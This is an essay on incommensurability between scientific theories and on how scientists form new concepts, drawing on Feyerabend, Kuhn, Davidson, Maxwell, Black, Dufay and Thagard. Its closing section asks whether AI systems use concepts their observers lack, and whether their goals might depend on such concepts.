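In 1962 Feyerabend was interested only in the concepts of universal theories. Anyone can test "all ravens are black" by looking at ravens, but to test a universal theory like Newton's theory of gravitation, a physicist must first derive something more specific from it, such as the path of a comet. Feyerabend applied his incommensurability thesis to universal theories only when people take them as descriptions of what the world contains and not just as tools for calculation. Kuhn considered Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories a model case of incommensurability, but Feyerabend denied this, since a theory of the planets isn't general enough.

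Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* attacks a popular account of scientific progress, in which scientists explain an old theory by deducing it from a new one, and the old theory's words keep their meanings. He argued that neither happens in the largest changes. Scientists replace the old theory's picture of what exists, and this changes the meanings of its main terms, including those used to report observations. "The ball fell down" meant something different to a medieval physicist, who thought the ball was heading for its natural place, than it does to someone who thinks the earth's gravity pulls it. Feyerabend called two theories incommensurable when the principles that fix the meanings of their main terms are inconsistent. Neither theory can then be deduced from the other, and their predictions neither imply nor contradict each other.

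Mass was one of his examples. In Newton's physics a body has one mass, which is the same however fast it moves. Physicists who use Einstein's theory can distinguish a body's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which grows with its speed relative to the observer:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg when it moves at 60% of the speed of light. At 300 metres per second, faster than most airliners, the two differ by about one part in two trillion. Many philosophers concluded that Newton's theory is just Einstein's theory at low speeds. Kuhn and Feyerabend both replied that getting nearly the same number does not make it the same concept.

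The philosopher Hartry Field gave a reason in 1973 to take this reply seriously. Newton believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer and that mass times velocity gives momentum. In Einstein's theory, rest mass satisfies only the first condition and relativistic mass only the second. Nothing satisfies both, so there is no simple answer to which one Newton was talking about. Field thought that Newton's word "mass" partly referred to each quantity, much as McLeish later suggested that "dephlogisticated air" partly referred to oxygen. He did not conclude that the two theories are incommensurable.

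Temperature and entropy were Feyerabend's other main examples. In classical thermodynamics, physicists defined both using Clausius's strict law that heat never passes unaided from cold to hot. That law has exceptions in the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. Feyerabend inferred that nothing has temperature or entropy in the old sense.

This is harder to accept than the claim about mass. If a false principle anywhere in a definition leaves the old term with nothing to refer to, then the old term "oxygen", defined partly as what makes acids, referred to nothing, because some acids contain no oxygen. Feyerabend meant only fundamental principles, but he needed a way to identify these without first deciding whether the concept had changed. The match between Clausius's and Boltzmann's values for entropy also counts against him.

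Feyerabend had a better argument from measurement. Someone who knows everything about how a voltmeter's needle moves still needs a theory to tell that it indicates voltage, or what voltage is. When scientists change their theory, they may have to reinterpret the same readings. A chemist who weighed a metal before and after burning it was once measuring phlogiston gained or lost, as Feyerabend says, and later was measuring oxygen. He thought the same was true of human observers, whose sensations may cause them to utter a sentence but do not determine what it means.

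### How Brownian motion could refute a theory

If two theories' predictions cannot contradict each other, it is hard to see how an experiment could decide between them. Feyerabend answered that scientists can test a theory by comparing it with a rival, even when checking its own predictions could not refute it. His example was Brownian motion.

Microscopists had known since the 1820s that tiny particles suspended in water never stop jiggling. If the heat of the water keeps them moving, then water at a single temperature is constantly turning heat into motion, which the strict second law of thermodynamics forbids. To show that this was happening, a physicist who had only classical thermodynamics would have had to measure the heat the water lost in pushing one particle around and match it against the particle's movements. Feyerabend thought nobody could do this in practice.

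In 1905 Albert Einstein used the kinetic theory to calculate how far such a particle should drift if molecules were hitting it from all sides. Along any one direction, the average of the square of the distance it travels in time *t* is

2*Dt*, where *D* = *kT*/(6π*ηa*).

*T* is the absolute temperature, *η* is the viscosity of the liquid, *a* is the radius of the particle and *k* is the constant from Boltzmann's formula for entropy. For a particle one thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at room temperature, the typical drift should be a little under a thousandth of a millimetre in one second. In four seconds the particle should drift only twice as far, because it keeps changing direction. Jean Perrin, a French physicist, measured the drift a few years later and confirmed the prediction.

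Classical thermodynamics gave no reason to expect these distances, but the kinetic theory predicted them. If the kinetic theory is right, the strict law is false. Physicists could therefore count a familiar fact as evidence against the old theory only after they had developed the new one. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should develop rivals even to theories that are doing well. His argument makes Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives worse, because scientists who have not thought of an alternative may also fail to recognise the evidence for it.

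The history fits this account fairly well, though not perfectly. In 1904, a year before Einstein's paper, Henri Poincaré remarked that Brownian motion seems to turn heat into motion before our eyes. Physicists who suspected this were usually already thinking about molecules, so the rival theory helped them see a problem, but they did not need Einstein's calculation to see it.

The example also counts against Feyerabend's more sweeping statements. He wrote that incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise". Perrin's results were distances under a microscope, which a physicist who doubted that molecules exist could read as well as anyone. Feyerabend could reply that this physicist and one who believed in molecules would get the same number but understand it differently. That is plausible for a temperature reading, but the two theories of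 heat did not disagree about what a thousandth of a millimetre is. Kuhn's later thesis fits the case better because, under that thesis, most words, including those for lengths and times, mean the same on both sides.

### Comparing things without a common measure

Feyerabend's use of Brownian motion should have made it clear that he thought incommensurable theories could be compared, but many readers took him to mean the opposite. Shapere (1998), for instance, reports in *Incommensurability* that for Kuhn and Feyerabend the two concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all". Both men repeatedly rejected this reading.

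Kuhn answered it in 1976 by going back to geometry. If the sides of a square are 1 metre long, its diagonal is √2 metres. No unit, however small, goes into both lengths a whole number of times, which is what "incommensurable" means. Anyone can still see that the diagonal is longer and work out that it is between 1.4142 and 1.4143 metres.

For theories, the missing unit is a language in which people could state both in full and check them against each other sentence by sentence. People can still compare theories in other ways. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's followers could each predict where Mars would appear on a given night and then check. Scientists can also ask which theory is simpler, covers more or leads to more new discoveries. Kuhn thought scientists share these values but weigh them differently, so reasonable people can disagree for a while about which theory is better. He did not think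 this made science irrational.

Kuhn and Feyerabend were partly responsible for the confusion. In 1962 Kuhn compared changing paradigms to a religious conversion, and Feyerabend's remark about comparable consequences is easy to read in the way he rejected. Both also held that science does not get closer to the truth as one theory replaces another. This is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody can say which theory is better, but Kuhn believed that later theories solve more problems than earlier ones.

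### Davidson's objection

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a radically different set of concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) notes that Kuhn explains the ideas of earlier scientists brilliantly in "our post-revolutionary idiom". If Kuhn can tell English readers what Aristotle meant by "motion", English seems able to express the idea.

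Davidson's main argument assumes that people with different conceptual schemes speak languages that cannot be translated into each other. If we met creatures whose sounds we could not translate at all, what reason would we have to think that they were speaking? We might look for signs that they have beliefs and intentions, since speakers need these. But Davidson thinks that we can't attribute very specific beliefs and intentions to someone without understanding what they say. It would not help if a Saturnian, whose language we could translate, told us that it was translating Plutonian, because we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

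Davidson rejects the suggestion that a scheme is whatever organises experience or fits the facts, whether or not we can translate it. He argues that people can organise only what they have already divided into separate things. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but an instruction to organise the closet itself and not its contents makes no sense. He also argues that a set of sentences that fits all the possible evidence is simply true, so a different scheme would be a set of sentences that is largely true but that we cannot translate. According to Davidson, we cannot understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. For example, we know what makes "*Schnee ist weiss*" true because we know that it means that snow is white.

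Davidson then turns to cases where part of a language can be translated and part cannot. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that they use the word "yawl" differently from you, rather than that they misjudged the mast's position. He thinks all interpretation works like this. We have to assume that other people are right about most things, because otherwise we could not begin to work out what they mean. This is known as the principle of charity. We can attribute any remaining disagreement to a difference in beliefs or a difference in concepts, and no evidence forces us to choose one over the other.

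If this argument works, it also raises a problem for the idea of an AI goal that nobody can describe. If nobody could say anything about what a system was aiming at, people would have little reason to think it was aiming at anything. The argument is much weaker if only part of the system's behaviour is puzzling. Researchers might understand how it plans, gets round obstacles and recovers from mistakes without being able to say what the outcomes it brings about have in common. They would then have ordinary grounds for thinking it had a goal, even though they could not yet state it.

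Davidson grants that people can make sense of a breakdown in translation if it is local enough, because they can still rely on the rest of the language. The thesis Kuhn defended from 1983 is about such local breakdowns. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, makes this point in Kuhn's defence and adds that failing to translate something is not the same as failing to understand it.

### Kuhn's reply: learning a second language

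Kuhn developed this second point in 1983. A translator replaces sentences in one language with sentences in another that have the same meaning. A historian who writes about phlogiston instead keeps the old word, describes what chemists applied it to, and explains which other words went with it, until the reader can follow an eighteenth-century argument. The historian writes in modern English, as Davidson says, but uses it to teach the reader some old chemistry. In the same way, an English speaker can learn Japanese from a textbook written in English, even though the textbook is not a translation.

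One of Kuhn's examples was the French adjective *doux*. English speakers translate it as "sweet" for honey, "soft" for wool, "bland" for soup and "gentle" for a slope. French speakers do not feel that they are switching between four meanings, and no single English word groups these things together. An English speaker who learns French can still acquire the concept, and can eventually say whether an unfamiliar cheese is *doux* without consulting the list of translations.

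An obvious reply is that English speakers could borrow the word, as they did with "phlogiston", which would make translating it trivial. Kuhn intended his no-overlap principle to block this reply. English speakers could adopt *doux* without much trouble because no laws depend on it, but if they adopted Ptolemy's "planet" alongside their own, they would have two sets of expectations about Mars. Kuhn thought that a bilingual person can hold both concepts but must keep track of which language they are using.

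This is a good answer if the borrower wants to use the old word for making predictions. It does not show that the old idea can't be expressed in modern English, as Kuhn sometimes claimed about Aristotle's ideas. "Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet, and believed that all planets go round the earth" is a clear sentence. It gives the membership of the old kind and the law that went with it, and a reader who understands it can predict what Ptolemy would have said about a newly discovered wandering body. But the reader can't accept both Ptolemy's law and modern astronomy, because the two conflict. So Davidson seems right that people can explain an unfamiliar concept in the language they have, and Kuhn seems right that people learn a new concept from the explanation instead of matching it to one they already had.

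Kuhn's experience of reading Aristotle supports both his own view and Davidson's. He began with a good translation, which rendered *kinesis* as "motion", and it misled him. He understood Aristotle only when he learned to use the word as Aristotle had. But he looked for another meaning because he couldn't believe that Aristotle had been so foolish, which is an application of Davidson's principle of charity.

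Language learners also need material to learn from. Aristotle left long texts that use *kinesis* in many contexts, so Kuhn could guess its meaning from one passage and test the guess on the next. If an AI system had a goal that required a new concept, there might be no text containing a word for that concept, and researchers would have to test their guesses on the system's behaviour or internal activity.

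### Can theories share a subject without sharing concepts?

Kuhn and Feyerabend both rejected scientific realism, the view that science gradually finds out what the world is really like. Sankey thinks that realists can accept a limited failure of translation without giving up their view. He starts from the philosopher Israel Scheffler's argument that two expressions can have different meanings and still refer to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star", for example, both refer to Venus. If two theories refer to the same things, they can make conflicting claims about them even if their terms differ in meaning.

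Many realists support this with a causal theory of reference, in which people first attach a word to something by naming a sample of it, and later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones. The word can then keep its reference even if everyone's beliefs about the thing turn out to be wrong. Sankey accepts that this theory is too simple. A sample belongs to more than one kind, and pointing at it does not show which kind is being named. The theory also has to allow for words like "phlogiston" that refer to nothing, and for words whose reference changes. So descriptions must help determine reference, but he thinks that giving them a limited role leaves little room for theories that are about entirely different things.

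Ptolemy and Copernicus classified the sun differently, but both could point to it. The sentence "The earth moves round the sun" names two particular heavenly bodies and uses no term for a kind of body, so they could disagree about it: Copernicus believed it and Ptolemy did not. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed the same thing in the third century BC, long before anyone revised the concept of a planet. A realist can say that Copernicus was right about this and Ptolemy was wrong, and that Copernicus also found a better way to classify heavenly bodies.

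The approach works less well where nobody can point to the thing in dispute. Newton could not point to rest mass rather than relativistic mass, since a body at low speed is a sample of both. An AI system's goal would pose a similar problem. Researchers could point to the system and say "whatever that is after", but they might be pointing at several things at once.

### Is there a good argument for the thesis?

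Mizrahi argues in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that philosophers have spent so long working out what would follow from the taxonomic thesis that they have neglected the more basic question of why anyone should believe it.

He first argues that the thesis does not follow from the fact that words change their reference. Zoologists use "kid" for a young goat, and most people also use it for a child, but nobody thinks that zoology and everyday speech have incompatible concepts. He makes a similar point about words that drop out of use. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could have added oxygen to their theory and said that a burning metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen, so the new concept would have supplemented the old one.

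The example of "kid" shows that a change of reference is not enough, but Kuhn did not need to say that it was. The no-overlap principle is about cases like "planet", where the two uses share members and come with conflicting laws, and neither is true of "kid". The phlogiston example is more serious, because several chemists did combine the two ideas. Even so, they could not add oxygen to Stahl's chemistry and leave the rest alone. A chemist who believed in both substances still had to decide whether metals were elements, and so which substances belonged to which kind.

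Mizrahi then asks whether the historical cases support a generalisation, and describes one that went differently. The second-century physician Galen held that blood passes from one side of the heart to the other through pores in the wall between them. Andreas Vesalius looked for the pores in the sixteenth century and could not find any. William Harvey later argued that blood circulates round the body, but he never found the connections between arteries and veins that his theory needed, and he was reluctant to accept the ones others had described. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi saw such connections in the lungs of frogs through a microscope. In Mizrahi's view, anatomists had dropped an old concept for a time and then added it to the new theory. He argues that a few selected examples cannot show what scientific revolutions are generally like, but he does not claim that this case refutes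 Kuhn.

He is right about that. Nobody has taken a fair sample of revolutions and counted how many involve incompatible sets of kinds, and Kuhn's favourite cases come mostly from physics, astronomy and chemistry. Defenders of the thesis might weaken it to cover only some revolutions. Mizrahi answers that the weaker thesis would explain and predict nothing, and would be no more useful than observing that some scientific discoveries turn out to be frauds.

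This last step goes too far. Knowing that malaria causes some fevers is useful to doctors because a blood test can tell them which ones. The no-overlap principle offers a similar but much rougher test. Someone can list what two groups of scientists put under a term, then check whether the lists partly overlap and whether the laws attached to them conflict. "Platinum" passes this test, but "planet" does not. The test doesn't show how often new concepts will clash with old ones, but people can apply it to each case before deciding whether to add a word or redraw the categories.

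## By what steps do scientists build a concept they lack?

A reader can learn Aristotle's concept of motion from his books, but the first person to form a concept has nobody to learn it from. Physicists in 1900 could reason about electromagnetic fields and physicists in 1700 could not, so somebody must have acquired that concept in between. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if people learn a concept by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess, they must already have the concept, because otherwise they could not think of the right guess. He concluded that nobody really learns basic concepts. Historians and psychologists have tried to work out the steps by which scientists form new ones.

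### Maxwell's imaginary machines

The English experimenter Michael Faraday had thought since the early 1830s that magnets act through something happening in the space around them. He pictured it as lines of force, the curves that iron filings form near a magnet. James Clerk Maxwell wanted to turn this picture into mathematics. The philosopher of science Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, argues that Maxwell had no solved problem from another field to copy. He had to build his own analogy, an imaginary machine that obeyed both the known laws of electricity and magnetism and the laws of mechanics.

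De Benedetto and Poth (2024), in *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, go through the series of machines that Nersessian finds in Maxwell's work of 1861–62. Maxwell began with a fluid full of spinning vortices. Magnetic lines of force behave as if they were under tension along their length and repelled each other sideways. A spinning vortex behaves in much the same way, because it bulges at the middle and shortens. Maxwell used this model to calculate the force on any small piece of the fluid, and his results agreed with established laws. But he could not use it to explain how magnetism is related to electric currents. The vortices would also rub against each other, because the touching surfaces of two neighbours spinning in the same direction move in opposite directions.

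Engineers solve this problem in gears by putting an idle wheel between two wheels that have to turn the same way. Maxwell likewise put layers of tiny particles between the vortices. *Maxwell, Boltzmann, and Hertz on Models and Analogies in Physics* (Howard, 2012) reproduces a passage in which Maxwell represents an electric current as the movement of these particles. He could now explain how a changing magnet produces a current in a nearby wire, since vortices that speed up push the particles along, but he still could not explain static electricity.

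He therefore made the vortices elastic. In an insulator, the particles could now shift slightly, twisting the vortices, and spring back later. While they were shifting they were moving, so Maxwell counted the shift as a brief current. As Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, describes, he added a term for it to the law connecting currents with magnetism. In modern notation the law is

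curl **H** = **J** + ∂**D**/∂*t*.

The left side measures how strongly the magnetic field circulates around a point, and **J** is the ordinary current there. The last term is Maxwell's addition, the rate at which the electric displacement **D** changes. It matters when a circuit has a gap, such as the space between two metal plates. While the plates are charging, a current flows in the wires but none crosses the gap. Under the old law, the calculated magnetic field depended on whether a physicist counted the current in the wire or in the gap. With the new term, the changing displacement in the gap exactly makes up for the missing current.

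An elastic material can also carry waves. The speed of a sideways wave is the square root of the ratio of the material's stiffness to its density, and Maxwell worked out this ratio for his medium from measurements on electric charges. He got a wave speed of about 310,700 kilometres per second, and the best direct measurement he had for the speed of light was about 314,900. He concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that causes electricity and magnetism.

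In 1865 Maxwell derived his equations again from general principles about energy and motion, without any vortices or idle wheels. Nersessian holds that he could do this only because he had worked through the models first. His resulting field stores energy and carries waves but, unlike a machine, does not have to be made of moving parts. None of the models was a field in this sense. This suggests, in answer to Fodor, that a scientist can combine requirements from several familiar subjects and find that only something nobody had thought of meets them all.

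Pierre Duhem later complained that Maxwell had made a mistake in the formula for elastic waves, and that the correct formula would have given a speed of about 220,000 kilometres per second, smaller by a factor of √2. If Duhem was right, the match with the speed of light was partly due to luck or wishful thinking. Luck seems more likely, because Maxwell told Faraday that he had worked out the formulae before he saw the measurements. The mistake weakens the claim that the model gave Maxwell the speed of light, but he still got the extra term by making the vortices elastic.

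A historian has to reconstruct Maxwell's steps long afterwards, but Nersessian's group also studied bioengineers while they worked, and saw how a borrowed concept can delay research. One laboratory grew networks of rat neurons on a grid of 64 electrodes and tried to teach them to respond to a stimulus in a consistent way. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish. The researchers called the bursts "noise", an engineering term for interference, and spent over a year finding out how to quiet them. They succeeded, but the neurons still did not learn. One researcher then built a computer simulation of such a dish, and the researchers noticed on its display that the bursts spread in only a few distinct patterns. They began to treat bursts as possible signals and invented a concept for the path that the centre of the activity follows across the dish. This helped them train the neurons.

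### Words before meanings

Children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what the words mean. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the psychologist Carey (2011) thinks that the list at first means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Between about two and three and a half, they learn to apply "one" to single things, then "two" to pairs, and so on up to three or four. Then they notice that each number word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it. From then on they can work out what "seven" means, though nobody has taught them to recognise sets of seven.

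Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The learner starts with a set of placeholder terms that have meaning only through their relations to one another, and gradually interprets them with the help of analogies and thought experiments. Scientists do something similar, but they have to invent the placeholders themselves. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler coined *vis motrix*, "moving force", for whatever the sun sends out to push the planets round. He spent years working out what it might be like by comparing it with light and magnetism. Newton's gravity descends from it, although Newton used gravity to explain why planets leave a straight path rather than why they move at all.

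Carey's best-known historical study, written with Marianne Wiser in 1983, looks at people who had not yet begun this process. The Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters in Florence between 1657 and 1667, had excellent thermometers. Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento* reports that the one they preferred for the weather read 13.5 degrees in melting ice and about 40 in the summer sun. Yet Wiser and Carey argue that the group lacked the concept of temperature, because they did not separate it from heat.

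In modern physics, a candle flame has a higher temperature than a warm bath, but the bath can give out more heat and so melt more ice. The Florentines' term "degree of heat" covered both ideas, so there is no single answer to whether the flame or the bath has more of it. According to Wiser and Carey, they thought of a hot body as a source that acts on a passive recipient. They measured the effect on the recipient and did not ask what the source had lost. They also took seriously the idea that bodies give out cold. In an experiment described in Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento*, they put a thermometer at the focus of a curved mirror to see whether the mirror would reflect the cold of ice as it reflects the heat of burning embers.

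It is hard to study the Florentines' concepts from their book. Their patron, Prince Leopoldo de' Medici, had its author leave out causes and explanations, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. But the members did have theories. Boschiero, in *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, uses their unpublished papers to argue that they chose experiments they could interpret in favour of their own views. Wiser and Carey's best evidence is that the Florentines did not measure quantity of heat, which such skilled experimenters would probably have tried to do if they had the concept.

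Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, separated the two concepts about a century later. He described what happens when someone mixes water at 100 degrees Fahrenheit with an equal volume of mercury at 150. If temperature measured heat, the mixture should settle halfway, at 125 degrees, but it settled at 120. The mercury had cooled by 30 degrees and the water had warmed by only 20. Black concluded that the mercury had lost just as much heat as the water had gained, and that a given amount of heat changes the temperature of mercury more. (With modern values the mixture would settle at about 116 degrees, which makes the difference even larger.)

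Black also left some ice and an equal amount of ice-cold water in the same cool room. The water warmed by 7 degrees in half an hour. The ice took 21 times as long to melt and reach the same temperature. If heat entered both at the same rate, the ice had taken in enough heat to warm an equal amount of water by 21 × 7 = 147 degrees, but its temperature had risen by only 8. The Florentines had used the steady reading in melting ice to mark their thermometers, but had not asked where the heat was going.

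Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, calls this sort of change differentiation. Another of her examples is Galileo's distinction between average speed and speed at an instant. Concepts can also merge, as when Galileo replaced Aristotle's natural and violent motion with a single concept of motion.

Students today usually meet heat and temperature through a formula such as

*Q* = *mc*Δ*T*,

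where *Q* is the heat that a body takes in, *m* is its mass, *c* depends on what it is made of, and Δ*T* is the change in its temperature. A student can memorise this while still thinking of heat and temperature as one thing, and learn the difference later by using it. This is bootstrapping as Carey describes it. Black had no such formula to start from, so the history of heat is better evidence that people can lack the distinction than that they get it by way of placeholders. Kepler's *vis motrix* fits that part of her account more closely.

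De Benedetto and Poth think that Carey does not explain clearly how a learner fills in a placeholder, and that Fodor's objection will stand until someone does. They discuss a computer program that learns number words by testing hypotheses about what each word means. The programmers supplied the materials for all the hypotheses in advance, so the program can select the right one but cannot form a new one. De Benedetto and Poth suggest that learners do on a small scale what Maxwell did, building a rough model out of what they already know, seeing where it fails to match the new words, and rebuilding it. This is plausible for counting, which they work through in detail, but it is a reconstruction of what children might be doing, and nobody has observed the models.

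### Experiments without a theory to test

Maxwell and Black both knew a lot about what they were trying to explain. In *Exploratives Experimentieren*, the historian Steinle studies what experimenters do when they know much less. He objects to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that experiments exist to answer questions set by a theory. Popper gave experiments two paragraphs in his main book on scientific method.

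Steinle's example is Charles Dufay, a French chemist who worked on electricity in 1733. Experimenters knew that a rubbed glass tube attracts a scrap of gold leaf, and that the leaf flies away after touching it. Otto von Guericke had seen a feather do this with a rubbed ball of sulphur some sixty years earlier. Dufay tried one material after another and arrived at the rule that an electrified body attracts things that are not electrified, passes some of its electricity to them on contact, and then repels them.

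Dufay brought a rubbed lump of copal, a resin, near a piece of gold leaf floating above his glass tube. Both the copal and the leaf were electrified, so he expected them to repel each other, but the copal attracted the leaf. He went back to his other materials and found that each behaved either like glass (rock crystal and wool) or like copal (amber and silk). He decided that there are two electricities, which he called vitreous and resinous, and that bodies with the same kind repel each other while bodies with different kinds attract. Nobody could have stated this rule using only the word "electrified", which is why Steinle (2006), in *Concept Formation and the Limits of Justification*, treats the episode as a case of concept formation.

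Dufay did have expectations, and the failure of one led him to the new categories. Bycroft finds that Dufay used strange effects both to discover regularities and to correct or confirm hypotheses. Steinle's claim holds up better if it means that Dufay neither had nor needed a theory of what electricity is. His hypotheses were about which bodies attract which.

Electric current is a similar case from 1820. Alessandro Volta had made the first battery in 1800. An electroscope, which detects electric charge, gave a reading when nothing joined the battery's two ends, and almost none when a wire joined them. Then the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted found that a compass needle turns near the joined wire. Blondel and Benseghir (2017) argue that people did not at first see this as an effect of a current, and that it pushed André-Marie Ampère into the experiments that gave him that concept.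 Ampère found that the needle also turns near the battery itself, so something was going round a complete circuit. He called it current, and used "tension" for what the electroscope detects. He made this distinction within weeks of hearing Ørsted's news.

Steinle (2002) begins *Challenging Established Concepts* by remarking that experiments are less well defined in newer fields. People exploring a new field may also arrive at different concepts. Ampère explained Ørsted's discovery by forces acting directly between pieces of current. Faraday explored the same effects and came to think in terms of curves in the surrounding space. In his book on the two men, Steinle traces how they went from the same starting point to incompatible theories, so the regularities they found did not settle which concepts they should use.

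### A computer weighs Lavoisier's argument

In *Explanatory Coherence* (1989), Paul Thagard wanted to explain how scientists choose between two systems of concepts once they have both. He described a program called ECHO and tried it on Lavoisier's attack on phlogiston. He entered eight pieces of evidence, six hypotheses about oxygen and six about phlogiston, and specified which hypotheses explain which evidence and which contradict each other. The oxygen hypotheses explained seven of the eight pieces, including the gain in weight and the loss of air, but not the fact that one burning body can set fire to another. The phlogiston hypotheses explained that fact and two others, that burning gives off heat and light and that metals can turn into calxes.

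ECHO gives each statement an activation between −1 and 1, where a positive value means acceptance. A hypothesis and the evidence it explains raise each other's activation, and contradictory statements lower each other's. When several hypotheses are needed for one explanation, they share the strength of the link, which favours theories with fewer assumptions. The evidence also gets a small constant boost. In each round, the program adds up the influences on a statement to get a total *n* and changes its activation from *a* to

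*a*(1 − *d*) + *n*(1 − *a*) if *n* is positive, or

*a*(1 − *d*) + *n*(*a* + 1) if *n* is negative,

where *d* is a small rate of decay. The program repeats this until the values stop changing. It accepted the oxygen theory and rejected phlogiston.

An obvious objection is that Thagard chose the inputs. He took them from *Reflections on Phlogiston*, which Lavoisier wrote to win the argument, and with seven explanations against three the result is no surprise. The contradictions matter even more. Thagard entered "phlogiston leaves the burning body" and "oxygen joins the burning body" as contradictory, and did the same for metals turning into calxes. But a chemist could accept both, and several did. If these two contradictions are removed from the 1989 version, no statement in the network can lower any other, and the program will accept oxygen and phlogiston together. (Thagard later added a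 rule that makes separate explanations of the same evidence compete.)

ECHO can fairly be defended as a model of Lavoisier's argument rather than the whole dispute. It shows that someone who agreed with him on each small point would have good reason to accept his theory as a whole. But chemists disagreed about the small points, and the program cannot help resolve those disagreements. It also doesn't explain where the concept of oxygen came from, since Thagard put that in at the start.

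### What set off each change, and how long it took

The table compares the five cases. The times depend a good deal on which event one counts from.

| Concept | What set off the work | What any answer had to satisfy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic field | Maxwell's wish to put lines of force into mathematics | Known electrical laws and the mechanics of each model | About 30 years from Faraday's first ideas, the last ten of them Maxwell's work |
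| Heat and temperature | Results with mixtures and melting ice that one quantity could not describe | Heat lost had to equal heat gained | About a century from the Florentines to Black |
| Two electricities | Copal attracted a leaf that it should have repelled | One rule for every material tried | Sixty years from Guericke's feather, then about a year |
| Electric current | A compass needle moved near a wire | Compass and electroscope readings | Twenty years from the first battery, then weeks |
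| Oxygen | Burnt bodies gained weight | Weights, and the explanations of burning and calcination | Ten to fifteen years from 1772 |

Surprises set off most of these changes, but Maxwell was mainly trying to give Faraday's idea a mathematical form. His method also depended on a great deal of earlier work. In 1733 there were no measured laws of electricity, so Dufay could not have built a mechanical model that obeyed them, but he could rub things and see what happened. Exploratory experiments are therefore a more natural way to begin, and modelling is a way to continue once people have reliable regularities to fit together.

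In the two quickest cases, most of the delay came before anyone did the key experiment. Earlier experimenters already had the copal and gold leaf that Dufay used, and compasses and batteries had been in the same laboratories for twenty years. These cases don't show that new concepts come quickly to people who look in the right place, because historians chose all of them for their success. Nobody has counted the people who built models or varied their experiments just as carefully without success.

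### Why scientists kept some concepts and dropped others

Maxwell developed his concept of the field from measurements of charges, magnets and currents, and it predicted waves of a kind nobody had detected. In 1887 and 1888, after Maxwell's death, the German physicist Heinrich Hertz used electric sparks to produce such waves, several metres long, and showed that they reflect and bend as light does. Successful predictions like this are good evidence that a concept applies to more than the cases it was made for. Dufay's categories also led to successful predictions, though more modest ones. Anyone who found that a new material repelled electrified glass could predict that it would attract electrified copal.

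Scientists also have more confidence in something they can detect in unrelated ways. In 1833 Faraday compared the electricity from rubbed glass, batteries, magnets, heated metals and electric fish. He checked whether each could produce effects such as turning a magnetic needle, breaking up a chemical compound and giving a shock. He found most of the effects, attributed the missing ones to weak sources, and concluded that the electricity was the same in every case.

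The methods have to be really independent, though. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of people reported seeing its effects on sparks and glowing screens. Nearly all these observations depended on someone judging by eye that a faint light had brightened slightly. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark. The observers kept reporting the same readings, and physicists outside France soon lost interest.

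The N-ray case also shows that a concept needs more than use by other people. It helps more if those people have no stake in the concept and apply it to their own problems, as Hertz did with the field. Applying a concept this way takes training. Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, doubts that changes in concepts explain scientific revolutions as fully as some of Kuhn's followers think. He puts more weight on habits that students pick up from worked examples. A student can understand a chapter perfectly and still fail its exercises, until they learn to see a new problem as like one they have already solved. If Bird is right, a definition alone will rarely teach people to use a concept, and its inventor also has to supply problems that it solves.

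A concept also has to fit with the others scientists rely on, and when only part of it fits, they often keep that part. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin proposed that there is one electric fluid, and that Dufay's two kinds of electricity are an excess and a shortage of it, which he called plus and minus. In the 1750s John Canton, an English schoolmaster, found that roughened glass can take on either kind, depending on what rubs it. So "vitreous" was a poor name, and Dufay had been wrong to think the kind depends only on the material. Physicists kept Franklin's signs and Dufay's rule about attraction and repulsion, but later gave up the fluids.

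Concepts that scientists later abandoned have passed some of the same tests. Newton calculated the speed of sound in air from its pressure and density, and his formula gives about 280 metres per second at freezing point, when the true speed is about 331. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the difference using caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. He reasoned that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape, so the caloric forced out by the squeezing warms the air and makes it springier. The correction multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of 1.4, or about 1.18, which gives 331. Caloric also fitted Black's experiments, and chemists and physicists across Europe used it. Maxwell's medium did at least as well. Most physicists still believed in it when Hertz found his waves, and gave it up only in the decades after Einstein's work of 1905. Morrison (2014), in *How fictional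 models shape science*, calls Maxwell's elastic vortices pure fiction.

In both cases the prediction did not depend on the part that turned out to be false. Laplace needed to assume only that air warms when compressed quickly, which is true whatever heat is. In 1865 Maxwell derived his equations without the vortices. Scientists can check for this while a concept is still new by leaving out one assumption at a time and seeing which predictions still follow. Laplace could have learned this way that the speed of sound was poor evidence for caloric, though not that caloric doesn't exist.

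## Do AI systems have concepts that people lack, and might their goals depend on them?

When Lavoisier worked out what happens to mercury calx, he could not have learned the concept of oxygen from anyone, because nobody had it yet. An AI system, by contrast, may already use a concept that its observers lack. A neural network has to group situations somehow to predict or act well, and it need not group them as people do. Its observers may therefore need to learn an existing concept rather than invent one, much as Kuhn had to when he read Aristotle.

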